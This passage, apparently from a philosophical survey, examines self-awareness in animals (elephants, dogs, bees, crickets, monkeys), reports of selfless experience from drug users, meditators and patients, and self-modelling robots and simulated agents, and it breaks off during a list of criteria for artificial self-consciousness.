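Some researchers have replaced the mirror with problems that an animal can solve only by taking its own body into account. Psychologists first used one such problem with toddlers, asking them to push a toy trolley attached to the mat they were standing on. The trolley would not move until the child stepped off the mat.

In 2017, Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik adapted a test of body awareness for 12 Asian elephants. Each elephant stood on a mat and had to pass a stick to a person. In test trials, the stick was tied to the mat, so the elephant's weight on the mat kept it from passing the stick. In control trials, the stick was not tied to the mat. On average, the elephants stepped off the mat in about 42 of 48 test trials, compared with about three of 48 control trials.

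Rita Lenkei, Péter Pongrácz and colleagues gave dogs a similar problem in 2021. Each dog stood on a small mat and had to pick up an object and give it to its owner. Dogs stepped off the mat more often and sooner when the object was attached to it than when the object was attached to the ground, where stepping off would not have helped. So they weren't just stepping off whenever an object was stuck.

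Dogs have generally failed the mirror test, perhaps because they care more about smells than about reflections. The mat test suits them better, and it is closer to what agents face outside a laboratory, where a body can block a path or weigh down a branch. But its connection with self-awareness is less direct. A dog might step off because it feels the mat pull at its paws. Even if it understands that weight on the mat is the problem, it could step off without representing that weight as *its own*, because walking away can only ever remove its own weight.

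### Fitting through gaps

An animal that runs or flies through gaps has to compare each gap with its own size. In 2020 Lenkei and colleagues let dogs approach openings in a panel, some comfortably large and others too small. The dogs took longer to approach the small ones and tried them less often. They hesitated before touching the opening, so they were not finding out only by bumping into it that they didn't fit.

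Pongrácz found a different pattern in cats in 2024. He tested them at home with one series of openings that became narrower and another that became lower. The cats slowed down or hesitated before the lowest openings but went through very narrow ones without hesitating. Cats can squeeze through narrow spaces, and he suggested that they rely on an estimate of their size mainly when an opening is uncomfortably low.

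Bumblebees also adjust their flight to the width of a gap relative to their own wingspan. Workers from one colony differ in size, so a gap wide enough for a small worker may be too narrow for a large one. In a 2020 study by Sridhar Ravi and colleagues, bees flew down a tunnel towards a gap that the researchers made wider or narrower. Before a narrow gap, a bee flew from side to side, which helps an insect judge the position of the edges. If the gap was narrower than its wingspan, the bee turned and flew through sideways.

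Bermúdez and Musholt would disagree about whether a cat sees a low opening as too low for itself or only as too low, as they do about the cup within reach. The cat's hesitation fits both views. A sudden change in body size would tell us more about what an animal has learned. If a dog wearing a bulky pack for the first time felt it brush against a doorpost, then immediately avoided different openings that it used to walk through, this would suggest that it could update one estimate of its size and use it for many purposes. An animal that had to learn again at each opening would have only separate habits. The dog's estimate would be closer than a habit to the mental file that Peacocke describes, but it would not prove that the dog was aware of itself.

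### Crickets and flies

Insects also distinguish the effects of their own actions from other events. A male cricket sings by rubbing its wings together, loudly enough to overwhelm its own hearing. In 2006, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig traced the cricket's protection against this to a single pair of nerve cells, which fire when it chirps and inhibit its hearing at exactly that moment. The cells still do so if the cricket makes the wing movements silently, so they respond to the motor command and not to the sound. When the researchers activated one of these cells in a resting cricket, its hearing became less responsive to outside sounds.

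In 2015, Anmo Kim and colleagues reported recordings from cells in fruit flies that detect the scene sweeping past. When a fly made a rapid turn, these cells received a signal opposite to the one the turn would be expected to cause through the eyes. This is more direct evidence of an efference copy than the circling of flies whose heads are upside down.

Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, connect the most basic bodily self-awareness with this ability to distinguish self-produced sensations from others. They think it may be present in any sentient animal. But the cricket makes this distinction with two cells and, as with other efference copies, nothing in the circuit has to represent the animal. If this counts as self-awareness, the term no longer implies that an animal is aware of itself as itself.

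### Declining a difficult test

Metacognition means monitoring or controlling one's own mental states, as when a student skips an exam question because she knows she can't remember the answer. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues taught a dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it avoid the choice. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones so close to the boundary between high and low that it often misclassified them.

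An animal that declines to classify a tone in the middle of the range may simply have learned that such tones rarely lead to a reward. Robert Hampton designed an experiment in 2001 to exclude this kind of explanation. A rhesus monkey saw a picture and waited. Before any test pictures appeared, it had to decide whether to take a memory test. If it took the test and chose the picture it had seen, it received a peanut. If it declined, it received a less attractive food pellet. Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests he made them take. They also declined more often when he had shown them no picture to remember.

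Suppose a peanut is worth 10 to the monkey, a pellet 6 and a wrong answer nothing. If the monkey has a probability *p* of answering correctly, taking the test is worth 10*p* on average. The monkey should decline when 10*p* is less than 6, or when *p* is below 0.6. To follow this rule, it needs something that varies with *p*, such as the strength of its memory.

Carruthers argues that such results don't require an animal to represent its own mind. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, and a monkey with only a weak belief about which picture it saw has a weak reason to take the test, so the certain pellet becomes more attractive. The monkey has to be uncertain, but it doesn't have to think that it is. On this view, uncertainty affects its choice as a thin branch affects whether it jumps, by changing how likely it is to succeed.

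Defenders of animal metacognition can point out that the monkey's choice depends on the state of its memory, which is a fact about its mind and not about the pictures. But the strength of a memory can influence a choice without the monkey representing it as the strength of a memory. This argument resembles the one about the fuel gauge, except that the information is about a mental state.

In 2007, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace taught two monkeys to bet many or few tokens on their answers in perception tasks. The monkeys then bet appropriately in a new memory task. Because the task and stimuli were new, the monkeys had evidently not learned separately which stimuli were difficult, which makes that simpler explanation harder to maintain. A general signal of likely failure would explain the result, but such a signal might not amount to the thought "I have forgotten". Still, an animal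 that can use the same signal in perception and memory partly meets the demand for recombination in Evans's Generality Constraint. If it could also use the signal to seek information, wait or ask for help, there would be less and less reason to deny that it had a simple concept of its own uncertainty.

### Self-experience in the sensorimotor loop

Phenomenologists attribute a basic form of self-awareness to animals without requiring them to pass any of these tests. In *Minimal self-sentience*, Baggio and Gallagher (2026) attribute pre-reflective self-awareness to animals based on the loop in which movement changes sensation and sensation guides further movement. They define sentience as an automatic bodily responsiveness that feels good or bad, through which an organism experiences its own interactions with its surroundings. They use William James's phrase "warmth and intimacy", which describes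 how one's body feels before one judges anything about it, to explain what makes this experience the organism's own.

Baggio and Gallagher defend this idea against two rival accounts. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks experience began when sensorimotor signals that had gone out to the body turned inward and formed loops in the brain, which would require a fairly advanced nervous system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth bases selfhood on the brain's predictions about the body's internal condition. They prefer Seth's account because it connects experience with staying alive, but they think it focuses too much on the brain. In their version, the brain, body and environment sustain experience together.

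The proposal could explain how an animal might be self-aware without recognizing its face or monitoring its memory. But the sensorimotor loop isn't a sufficient explanation by itself. The cricket has a loop, and so does a sponge that detects a change in the water it pumps. If any such loop is enough for experience, experience is very widespread, and we would need a reason to believe this. If the loop must also *feel* good or bad, then the feeling is what makes the animal sentient, and evidence of a loop doesn't show that the animal has the feeling.

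Browning and Veit treat self-awareness as one of several dimensions along which consciousness can vary, so an animal could feel pain without experiencing a self. This contradicts the claim that every conscious experience includes awareness of its subject. But their definition of self-awareness is demanding, since it requires experiencing a self as an agent in space and time. Baggio and Gallagher could accept that many animals lack this and still hold that an animal's pain includes some minimal self-awareness.

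*A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) recommends studying the self separately from consciousness. It builds on Gallagher's pattern theory, in which a self consists of interacting bodily, emotional, social, cognitive and other factors, none of which is essential. For example, an elephant may have a highly developed social self, while an octopus's self may extend more to the objects it uses. This approach encourages researchers to compare animals without ranking them by how closely they resemble humans. However, an animal can easily count as having a self under this approach. The paper cites hermit crabs, which protect themselves with shells, as an example of the extended factor. But a crab could use a shell without any awareness of itself, so finding part of the pattern in an animal doesn't show that it is self-aware.

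### What behaviour leaves open

A sceptic can accept every reliable result and explain them all as the use of self-related information. The bee uses information about its width, the elephant about its weight and the monkey about its memory. This explanation is most plausible when the information comes through a channel that can only carry information about the animal itself, as with a cricket's motor commands. It is less plausible for the wrasse that scraped its throat after seeing a photograph, because the fish had to connect an image with itself. The sceptic can reply that experience with the mirror created a direct link between that face and scraping. To test this, researchers could paint the mark on other parts of the body in the photograph. If a fish scraped the corresponding part each time, it would be using a map of its body, and a single learned link would no longer be a convincing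 explanation.

Behaviour can show what information an animal has about itself, how it combines that information and how many purposes it can use it for. Whether any of this comes with experience is a further question, and Gennaro's *Consciousness* describes two common ways of answering it. One is to argue by analogy that an animal probably feels pain if it behaves as we do when we are in pain. The other is to infer experience as the best explanation of the animal's behaviour, as physicists inferred electrons from their effects.

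Both arguments work better for pain than for self-awareness. People know what pain feels like, and it usually changes their behaviour. It is much less clear what the minimal self-awareness in an experience would change, since people who deny that it exists catch balls and answer questions just as well as people who defend it. If it makes no difference to behaviour, no experiment on an animal can show that it best explains what the animal does.

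Researchers often appeal to Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Gennaro points out that this differs from preferring the simplest theory overall. If a chimpanzee and a child both touch a mark after looking in a mirror, it may be simpler to explain both actions in the same way. But that shared explanation need not involve a self-concept. Someone who cannot believe that the wrasse has a concept of itself can conclude that chimpanzees and two-year-olds might also pass the mirror test without one.

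## Reports of experience without a self

Unlike chimpanzees, people can tell us whether they were aware of themselves during an experience, and some say they have been conscious without any self-awareness. If even one of them is right, then (b), the claim that every conscious experience includes awareness of its subject, is false.

People who report experiences without a self don't deny that somebody had the experience. Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, compare such reports to a meditator saying "There was no time". She means that she no longer felt time passing, even though the clocks kept running. Similarly, when she says "There was no me", she means that she still existed but wasn't aware of herself.

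### Losing one kind of self-awareness or all of them

*The varieties of selflessness* (Millière, 2020) lists six ways in which a person might be conscious of herself as herself. She might think about herself, or she might be aware of her location, her body, her bodily actions, her mental states or her mental actions as her own. Millière argues that a person can lack any one of the six and still be conscious, though he doesn't assume that all six exist.

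Someone working out *x* in *x*² + 5 = 13 − 4 probably isn't thinking about herself. A deafblind woman told an interviewer that when she lies in the bath, she often loses all sense of where she is, and the boundaries of her body vanish. In a small proportion of dreams, people have no bodily sensations and no dream body. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient has no sense of moving it.

Each of these people may still be self-aware in another way. Some bodiless dreamers say they were a moving point of awareness, so they still seemed to be somewhere. Millière calls such states partially selfless. They count against specific claims, such as the claim that people are always aware of their bodies, but a defender of (b) can still say that every experience includes at least one of the six kinds of self-awareness. Refuting that would require a case in which someone lacks all six at once,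 which Millière calls total selflessness.

### What people report

The table gives examples of reports that philosophers discuss. Millière and Newen quote the psilocybin user and the person with depersonalisation, and Coseru quotes the meditator. The last two rows describe complaints that some people with schizophrenia make.

| Who reports it | What seems to be missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
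| A user of psilocybin, a psychedelic drug | Body, location, personal history and the passage of time | Experience with almost no content |
| A mindfulness meditator | An "I" that experiences, chooses and thinks, and any division between self and world | The same contents of experience as before |
| A person with depersonalisation | Personal identity, and ownership of body, speech, thoughts and emotions | The body, speech, thoughts and emotions themselves |
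| A patient with thought insertion | The sense of having produced a thought, or of owning it | The thought, in the patient's own mind |
| A patient with a delusion of control | The sense of causing a movement | The feeling of the movement |

Philosophers use the term "ego dissolution" for the loss of a sense of self under psychedelics. Millière and Newen take six accounts of drug experiences from Erowid, a website that collects them. They chose these six because each describes a missing self, so the sample can't show how common the experience is. Erowid also can't confirm what each person took or how much.

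Coseru quotes Sean, a participant in Rick Strassman's research on the drug DMT, who saw a yellow-white light and felt that he had no self, thoughts, time or space. Researchers could give volunteers different doses in a laboratory, and then the same questionnaire, to find out whether such reports become more common as the dose rises. But if a volunteer agrees that she "lost all sense of self", researchers still won't know which of the six kinds she lost.

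Sean also said that he became part of the light. Lin (2021), in *Memory and retrospective reports of totally selfless states of consciousness*, gives several reasons someone might report a missing self. The self might seem to expand until it includes everything, or only one of several feelings of self might stop. The person might also realize that she never had such a feeling, which would be an even bigger problem for (b).

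Sean's account fits an expanding self about as well as a missing one, and so does the account of the mindfulness meditator, who said "I had become the unfolding of that experience". Narayanan (2022), in *Self model and selflessness*, interprets non-pathological reports in general as describing a changed relation between the self and the world, which wouldn't contradict (b). The psilocybin account is harder to interpret that way, because the user lost any sense of having a body, being somewhere or having been anyone.

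Thomas Metzinger uses the term "minimal phenomenal experience" for the simplest kind of consciousness, which some meditators report as pure awareness. *The Functional and Embodied Nature of Pre-reflective Self-consciousness* (Gärtner, 2023) quotes a passage in which he says that it includes no location in time or space, no sense of bodily or mental agency, and nothing that the person identifies with. Some of the evidence comes from individual meditators, including one with about 20,000 hours of practice who could reliably enter a state without any sense of location.

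In 2021 Alex Gamma and Metzinger published a questionnaire about meditators' experiences of pure awareness. A questionnaire can reach many more people than an interview, but meditators may have learned from teachers or books that awareness has no self in it. Coseru therefore questions whether reports from meditative traditions only describe an experience or also express a doctrine about it. Worden (2025), in *Consciousness, Self and Language*, notes that the reports in Metzinger's 2024 book are a selected sample, mostly from experienced meditators. Metzinger warns of "theory contamination", in which people reinterpret an experience to fit a theory when they later describe it.

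Doctrine probably doesn't explain every such report. Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who suffered a head injury in a car accident, described an awareness with "no I as its subject and no content as its object". He was not meditating, but his injury could have affected his memory of the episode.

People with depersonalisation disorder often feel disconnected from their bodies, or as if their bodies were absent or dead. Unlike people with delusions, they don't believe this is true. One person Millière quotes felt "like a floating mind in space" and saw hands that didn't seem real. This suggests that they had lost the sense of owning a body, but not all self-awareness, since feeling like a floating mind is still a way of being aware of oneself. Someone distressed that her thoughts don't feel like her own also seems to be aware of herself as the person they should belong to. As with the drug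 reports, a couple of striking quotations can't show what most people with the disorder experience.

Some people with schizophrenia say that another person's thoughts are in their minds (thought insertion), or that another person is moving their bodies (delusions of control). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing dispute about what has gone wrong. Patients might lack a sense of agency or ownership, the disturbance might arise only when they reflect, or they might have an additional experience of alienation.

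Coseru argues that an inserted thought feels intrusive because it occurs in the patient's own stream of consciousness. If the thought seemed to be in someone else's mind, the patient would have no reason to complain of an intrusion. This is a convincing reply to the use of thought insertion against (b). The patient may be wrong about who produced the thought, but not about who is having it. Surveying more patients would settle little unless the questions distinguished producing a thought from having it, because "Is this thought yours?" could mean either.

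### Does remembering an episode require self-awareness at the time?

The most direct defence of (b) is that nobody could report an experience without a self as her own. Metzinger raised this objection in 2003, although he thinks consciousness without self-consciousness may be possible. He asked how an episode without a self could become part of someone's autobiographical memory, and called reports of such episodes a "performative self-contradiction". Gallagher extends his argument about trance, which has the same form, to these reports in a passage that Coseru quotes. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti had already argued that remembering an object includes remembering that one perceived it.

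Millière and Newen set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. People who report selfless episodes describe them as experiences that they themselves had, and as lacking all self-awareness.
2. A person can accurately remember an experience as her own only if she was self-aware when she had it.
3. Nobody can therefore accurately remember a selfless experience as her own.
4. The reports are therefore at least partly wrong.

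The argument shows only that we could not learn about selfless episodes in this way, not that they never happen. It depends on premise 2, which Millière and Newen reject because they think remembering involves reconstruction. When a woman remembers a concert, her brain retrieves the gist of what she experienced, then adds other information to construct a fuller scene, which she can report.

A person's memory of an experience can involve two kinds of self-awareness. The experience itself may have included self-awareness, such as a sense of where she was sitting. She may also be aware that the memory comes from an experience she had. To report an experience that lacked self-awareness, she needs only the second kind, which her brain could add when she remembers.

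Millière and Newen suggest that the brain keeps track of where its memories come from. For example, someone who imagined a scene can usually remember imagining it. The order of events also helps people recognize a memory as their own. The psilocybin user remembered losing the self one part at a time, and then objects, concepts and finally a "me" returning. The episode without a self came between experiences that the user could easily recognize as personal.

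A memory trace can carry information about someone's past without representing that person, because only their own experiences leave traces in their memory. Similarly, a woman who finds a picture of an empty beach on her phone can know that she took it, even though she isn't in it, because nobody else uses the phone and she remembers taking the pictures before and after it.

Millière and Newen also discuss R.B., a man who could remember events from before a head injury, including his part in them, but felt as if they had happened to someone else. His case shows that a person can remember the contents of an experience without the sense that the memory is his own. But R.B. lost that sense for experiences in which he had presumably been self-aware. Lin points out that someone who remembers an experience without self-awareness as her own would be the opposite case.

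Lin also considers Sven Bernecker's view that a genuine memory can omit parts of the original experience but can't add any. On this view, someone who remembers being self-aware during a selfless episode doesn't have a genuine memory of it. She might genuinely remember the episode as selfless while knowing the memory is hers, but Lin finds such a recollection as strange as the episode itself. Lin also doubts whether knowing a memory is one's own is enough to report that the experience happened to oneself. This doubt seems too strong, since anyone who knows that she is remembering an experience can infer that she had it.

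Coseru applies a related argument to cessation, a meditative state in which all mental activity is supposed to stop. He thinks some self-revealing aspect of consciousness must persist, because otherwise nobody could recognize afterwards that the state had occurred, or to whom. But a patient who wakes from an anaesthetic can tell from the clock that she was unconscious for two hours, and she doesn't wonder who was unconscious. The Sautrāntikas, a Buddhist school in this debate, held that a living body with working senses was enough for consciousness to start again after cessation.

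Premise 2 is therefore poorly supported, but rejecting it doesn't make the reports reliable. If memory reconstructs the past, it can leave out self-awareness as well as add it. A woman may remember the music at a concert but not the pressure of her seat, although she felt it at the time. Lin warns that failing to remember any self-awareness is different from having had none.

Millière and Newen reply that defenders of (b) must explain why we should distrust these reports in particular, and note that careful interviews can reduce the risk of invented memories. But one reason for particular caution is that pre-reflective self-awareness is supposed to be implicit and unattended, which would make it easy to forget, especially after a drug or a head injury. Asking people during the episode would avoid the delay, but a person who understands the question "Are you aware of yourself?" may become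 self-aware in answering it.

### Which claims the reports threaten

In *Being for no-one*, Letheby (2020) argues that defenders of for-me-ness face a dilemma. On one understanding, for-me-ness is clearly missing from some psychedelic experiences. On another, it survives, but only because its defenders have redefined it in a way that conflicts with their own claims and methods. By redefining it, they concede that someone can be conscious without being self-conscious.

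Coseru accepts that people can lose their sense of space, time, agency and biography. He insists only on for-me-ness, which he thinks distinguishes conscious states from unconscious ones. If for-me-ness is read thinly, no report can count against his view, but he then claims little more than that the person was conscious.

The reports are also weak evidence against a stronger version of (a), which says that people are always aware of their experience in some further way. A practitioner of transcendental meditation described "silent consciousness without content or activity". If this is accurate, the practitioner may have been aware of being conscious without being aware of anyone who was conscious, so (a) could be true of the episode and (b) false. Even this account is ambiguous, because the practitioner at first recognized in that consciousness "the essence of my own self".

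The reports count most strongly against claims that one particular kind of self-awareness, such as awareness of one's location or body, is necessary for experience. They also give some reason to doubt, but don't refute, the claim that every experience includes at least one of the six kinds.

Everyone who gave these reports had language. Worden speculates, without new data, that the self missing from meditative states is a product of language. If this is right, infants and animals never had the self that meditators lose. The reports would then not show whether infants and animals have a simpler kind of self-awareness, or whether the meditators kept it.

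### Acting during these episodes

If someone could act intentionally while lacking all self-awareness, agency would not require it. Some people do keep acting with a diminished sense of self. The person with depersonalisation in the table still spoke, though the speech seemed to have nobody behind it. Coseru mentions Galen Strawson's argument that people can manage their daily lives without a felt sense of personal identity. Strawson uses testimony from Iris Murdoch and A. J. Ayer, who said they had no such feeling. But someone who lacks this feeling may still have other forms of self-awareness, such as knowing where a cup is in relation to her, feeling her hand close around it and thinking "I need some coffee".

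Skilled performers may stop thinking about themselves while they concentrate. Millière cites a questionnaire on which 747 people who took part in various sports averaged 3.92 out of 5 for loss of self-consciousness. Among 236 music students performing for an examination, the average was 3.12, close to the middle of the scale. One statement they rated was about not being concerned with what others thought of them. A pianist could agree with this because she had forgotten about the examiners, while still feeling that her hands were her own. The scores therefore support the idea that people can act without thinking about themselves, but not that they can act without any self-awareness.

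The reports that come closest to total selflessness involve much less action. The deafblind woman was lying in a bath. The psilocybin user had been recording and commenting on the experience, but became unable to do either as the sense of self disappeared. Losing self-awareness might have made these actions impossible, or the drug might have disrupted self-awareness and the ability to act separately.

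A more informative experiment would give volunteers a simple task throughout the episode, such as pressing a button when they heard a high tone but not a low one. Suppose a volunteer kept responding correctly during a period that she later described as lacking all six kinds of self-awareness. She would still need information about the position of her hand, as (c) requires, but her performance would be evidence that she could use that information without being aware of herself. If she could also follow a new rule introduced during that period, her responses would be harder to dismiss as habit.

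## Robots and other artificial agents

Hurley allowed that a sophisticated robot might act intentionally without being conscious. Such a robot could have a perspective in her sense, but it would not be self-conscious, because it would lack conscious contents. Engineers can therefore find out how much of a perspective they can build without first settling whether machines have experiences.

### Robots that model their own bodies

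Most robots depend on a description of their body that an engineer wrote. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out the layout of its own body. It had eight motorized joints, and sensors for its joint angles and the tilt of its body. The procedure was:

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records the sensor readings.
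2. Its program searches for 15 models of the body that would explain the readings, each connecting the parts in its own way.
3. The program finds a movement for which the models predict very different readings. The robot makes that movement, and the program uses the result to improve the models.
4. After 16 rounds, the program tries out ways of walking on the most accurate model, and the robot performs the best one.

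The third step makes each movement informative. If every model predicts that lifting a leg will tilt the body forwards, the robot learns little by lifting it. If half predict a forward tilt and half a backward one, the result counts against half of the models. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and found a different way to walk.

Newer robots can learn about their bodies from video. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson describe robots that learn from brief recordings of their own movements to predict where their bodies will go. They use these predictions to plan movements, and to detect damage and recover from it. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, filmed robots carrying out random commands. A neural network learned how each visible point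 on a robot moves when the commands change slightly:

Δx = J(x)Δu

Here Δu is the change in the motor commands, Δx is the resulting movement of the point x, and J(x) gives the effect of each motor on that point. After this training, a single camera was enough to control the robot, even if it was soft and had no sensors of its own.

The four-legged robot contains a representation of its body, which the people catching balls did not need. It also does well on Bermúdez's three marks. Its joint sensors carry information only about its own joints, they affect how it walks, and a reading can be wrong about an angle but not about whose joint it is. A robot that relies on video lacks this immunity to error. If an engineer pointed its camera at an identical robot, the program would control the first robot's motors using the second robot's position.

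Such a mistake would look like taking another body for one's own, but the robot with the label "R" on its map could make it too, because its program treats whatever robot the camera shows as the one its motors move. The program needs no further idea of that body as *its own*. Hurley's standard is also harder to meet than Bermúdez's. It requires the effect of the information to vary with what the agent wants, and the four-legged robot had only the goal its builders gave it.

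### An agent with a simulated body

Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, a preprint, tries to build in the kind of bodily self-awareness that phenomenologists describe. The agent is a program that moves around a grid of 15 by 15 cells and sees only the eight cells next to it. What it sees is less noisy towards the right of the grid. Its "body" is a single number, *u*, which stands for how well it is doing and changes at each step:

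new *u* = 0.995*u* − 0.002 − 0.001*m* + 0.05*A*

Here *m* is 1 if the agent moved and 0 if it didn't, and *A* runs from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. If *u* is 0, a move within the top row raises it to 0.022, while staying still in the bottom row lowers it to −0.027. The agent senses *u* only through a signal that flattens out at high and low values, along with noisy information about the neighbouring cells.

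The agent receives no reward. It learns to predict what it will see next and how each action would change *u*. Errors in predicting its body feed into a slowly changing internal state, which Pae calls the agent's perspective. This state affects how the agent processes what it senses. A separate part of the training, called conation, makes the agent favour actions it predicts will be good for its body.

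Pae trained the complete agent and two versions that each lacked one connection, with 30 runs of each. Pae tested whether the body left a trace in the perspective by lowering *u* by 0.08 at each of 20 steps, then comparing the next 80 steps with a run without these reductions. The table gives the median results. The top right zone covers a ninth of the grid and is the best place for both the agent's body and its predictions.

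| Version of the agent | Time in the top right zone | Time in the bottom zones | Shift in the perspective after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| Without conation | 38.4% | 14.6% | 0.19 |
| Without the link from body to perspective | 70.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 |

Like the others, agents without conation learned to predict what was good for their bodies, but they used those predictions less. This is not surprising, because conation consists in training the agent to act on them. That training also used the true value of *u*, which the agent could not fully sense.

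The last row matters more for agency. Agents whose bodies barely affected their perspective went to the right places as reliably as the complete agents. The part of the design meant to capture embodied self-awareness therefore made no difference to where the agent went. Pae accepts this, and treats being affected by one's bodily history as a separate role from being disposed to act on it.

The trace in the perspective may be weak evidence that the agent has a point of view. After the shock, the complete agent processed identical inputs differently, but a car with worn suspension also responds differently to the same road because of past wear, and it has no point of view. The agent has a simple version of Hurley's perspective, because it predicts how its actions will change what it senses. Its body signal also carries information only about the agent and, with conation, directly affects what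 the agent does. But the results do not show that the agent represents the body as its own. Pae does not claim that the agent is conscious, and names the simple grid and the one-number body as limitations.

### Signals about the sender

In another preprint, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked whether agents with no human language would develop signals about themselves. They avoided language models, since a model trained on human text could use "I" simply because people do.

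Two agents played a cooperative game lasting ten steps. Each had a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it saw only at the start. At every step, each agent had to choose one action that suited its own state and another that suited its partner's. The second was

(partner's state + context + step) mod 3

where the context was a number the agent could see for itself. If the partner's state was 2, the context 4 and the step 3, the sum was 9 and the correct action was 0. An agent could send one of six signals or stay silent. The signals had no meaning at first, and both agents earned a reward when all their actions were correct.

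Communication raised the agents' accuracy about each other's states from 33% to 91%. Each pair developed its own code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, signals gave no benefit on average and worsened performance in 51 of 90 combinations.

Wu and Xiao call a signal indexical if it mainly carries information about its sender, follows the same rule in every context, and is necessary for success. A car's fuel gauge is indexical by this definition because it shows the car's own fuel level, works the same way on every road, and makes the driver less likely to run out of fuel. Their agents always knew which channel a signal came through, so no part of the signal had to stand for the sender. The agents resemble the Z-landers, who could report rain without representing where it was raining.

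In some runs, each agent received an echo of its last signal, which was replaced at random a quarter of the time. Each signal carried a small penalty, so agents had a reason to stay silent unless a signal was useful. To test how agents responded to errors, Wu and Xiao then deliberately altered signals and measured how much more likely an agent was to send another at the next step. The table gives the change in percentage points.

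| What the agent received during training | After its own signal was altered | After its partner's signal was altered |
|---|---|---|
| An echo of its last signal | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| Its own signal from a different game | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| No echo | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Both agents' signals, unlabelled and in random order | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The agents learned to respond only when the echo carried information about the signal they had just sent, rather than reacting to any unexpected input. Their networks stored the signal they had selected, not the altered one that went out, so they had something to compare the echo with. The efference copy explanation of the circling fly involves the same kind of comparison.

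In the last row, agents had no indication of which signal was their own. Wu and Xiao conclude that the agents learned to tell their own signals from their partner's, but a simpler rule could produce much of this pattern. An agent that had selected signal 3 could check whether a 3 was among the two signals it received, and send another if not. It could then treat the remaining signal as its partner's. This would separate the two sources without representing either agent. Agents reacted less to changes in their partner's signal, which might mean that they sometimes mistook it for their own, but Wu and Xiao did not test for this directly.

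The agents were also more likely to respond to an error when another signal would help their partner more. An error at the first step after the start made another signal 36 points more likely, and that signal raised the partner's accuracy by 25 points. Two steps later, when the partner usually knew the sender's state already, an error made another signal only 3 points more likely, and the signal raised accuracy by 1 point. In another version, an agent's state sometimes changed during the game, and the agent then usually signaled its new state instead of repeating the old signal. This behavior goes beyond a fixed reflex and comes closer to Hurley's standard, although everything the agents learned served a single reward.

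The effect varied between runs. When errors occurred naturally, only three of the ten pairs often sent a correction, and two hardly ever did. The versions with unlabelled signals and with changing states had only five runs each. Wu and Xiao don't claim that the agents are conscious, and say that the results don't meet the full requirements of any theory of consciousness.

### Whether a self needs a living body

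In *Why is anything conscious?* (2024), Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica think that a self begins with distinguishing what one causes from what one merely observes. Their example is Bob, who has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains. If Bob wants rain, forcing Alice to put on her raincoat will not produce it. To predict what will happen, he needs to distinguish "Alice is wearing a raincoat" from "Alice is wearing a raincoat because of me".

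The second description contains something the first lacks. An organism that learns what its own interventions have in common has what Bennett and colleagues call a first-order self. Their argument for why it needs one is roughly:

1. An organism sometimes does better if it treats a change it caused differently from the same change when it only observed it.
2. It can do this only if something inside it differs between the two cases.
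3. Organisms that learn efficiently will acquire the most general marker that separates the cases.

Such a marker requires a body complex enough to tell the two cases apart and a need to do so. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a housefly has a first-order self but a nematode worm does not, although the worm can learn. A hungry nematode searches at random, while a bee can fly back to food it has already found. A second-order self is a model of how another creature sees oneself, as when a raven pretends to hide food in one place because another raven is watching.

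So far, the argument could apply to a machine. The agents that received unlabelled signals learned to respond differently to changes in their own signals and in their partner's. But Bennett and colleagues also hold that experience begins with the first-order self because organisms interpret everything in terms of what is good or bad for them, or as they put it, "death grounds meaning". A bacterium is attracted to glucose without treating it as an object with properties. In larger organisms, many cells and organs are attracted and repelled at once, and Bennett and colleagues think that experiences such as hunger or the smell of coffee consist of complex patterns of attraction and repulsion.

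On this view, a body is part of experience itself, and an artificial system could not replace it. Computers also adapt mainly in their software, whereas organisms adapt at every level, from cells to organs to behaviour. The agent in Pae's grid has a number that rises and falls, but the computer runs the program just as well when the number is low.

The formal argument supports the need for the marker much better than it supports the claim about experience. It shows that a creature must register what it has caused, but the cricket does something similar with a pair of nerve cells. Bennett and colleagues reply that a creature without the felt quality would be less efficient, so an exact copy of a person without experience is impossible. But they assume that the attraction and repulsion are themselves felt. If attraction and repulsion could have the same effects without being felt, the copy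 would be just as efficient.

A broader doubt is whether running any program could be enough for consciousness. Computational functionalism holds that the right computations are enough, whatever carries them out. Rousse (2026) considers this view dubious in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, citing Anil Seth and Ned Block for arguments that experience may require life, but regards the question as ultimately empirical.

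If the doubt is right, no improvement in a robot's model of itself will give it pre-reflective self-consciousness. But someone who thinks life is necessary still has to say what living things contribute. If they contribute the ability to regulate themselves, repair themselves or act to survive, an engineer could try to build a machine that does the same. If they contribute the chemistry of cells, we need a reason to think that experience depends on it. Hurley suggested that a living agent may be conscious, but also didn't explain what being alive contributes.

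### Standing behind a belief

A machine might have no experience and still be able to reason about its own beliefs. Rousse distinguishes pre-reflective self-awareness, which is said to come with any experience, from reflective self-consciousness, the ability to make up one's mind and answer for the result. For example, a woman sees dark clouds and a food truck closing its window, and concludes that the truck is closed. She treats what she sees as evidence, and she should withdraw her conclusion if the window reopens. Rousse thinks a cat that has learned to expect food at the sound of a tin opener has experiences but not reflective self-consciousness, because it cannot ask whether its expectation is justified.

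Hurley would object if this meant that the cat never acts for reasons, since for her acting for a reason doesn't require being able to justify it. But she and Rousse could agree that justifying a belief takes more than the cat has. Rousse proposes that an artificial system with reflective self-consciousness would need to:

- keep track of what it has claimed, as commitments that last from one interaction to the next;
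- notice when new evidence conflicts with them;
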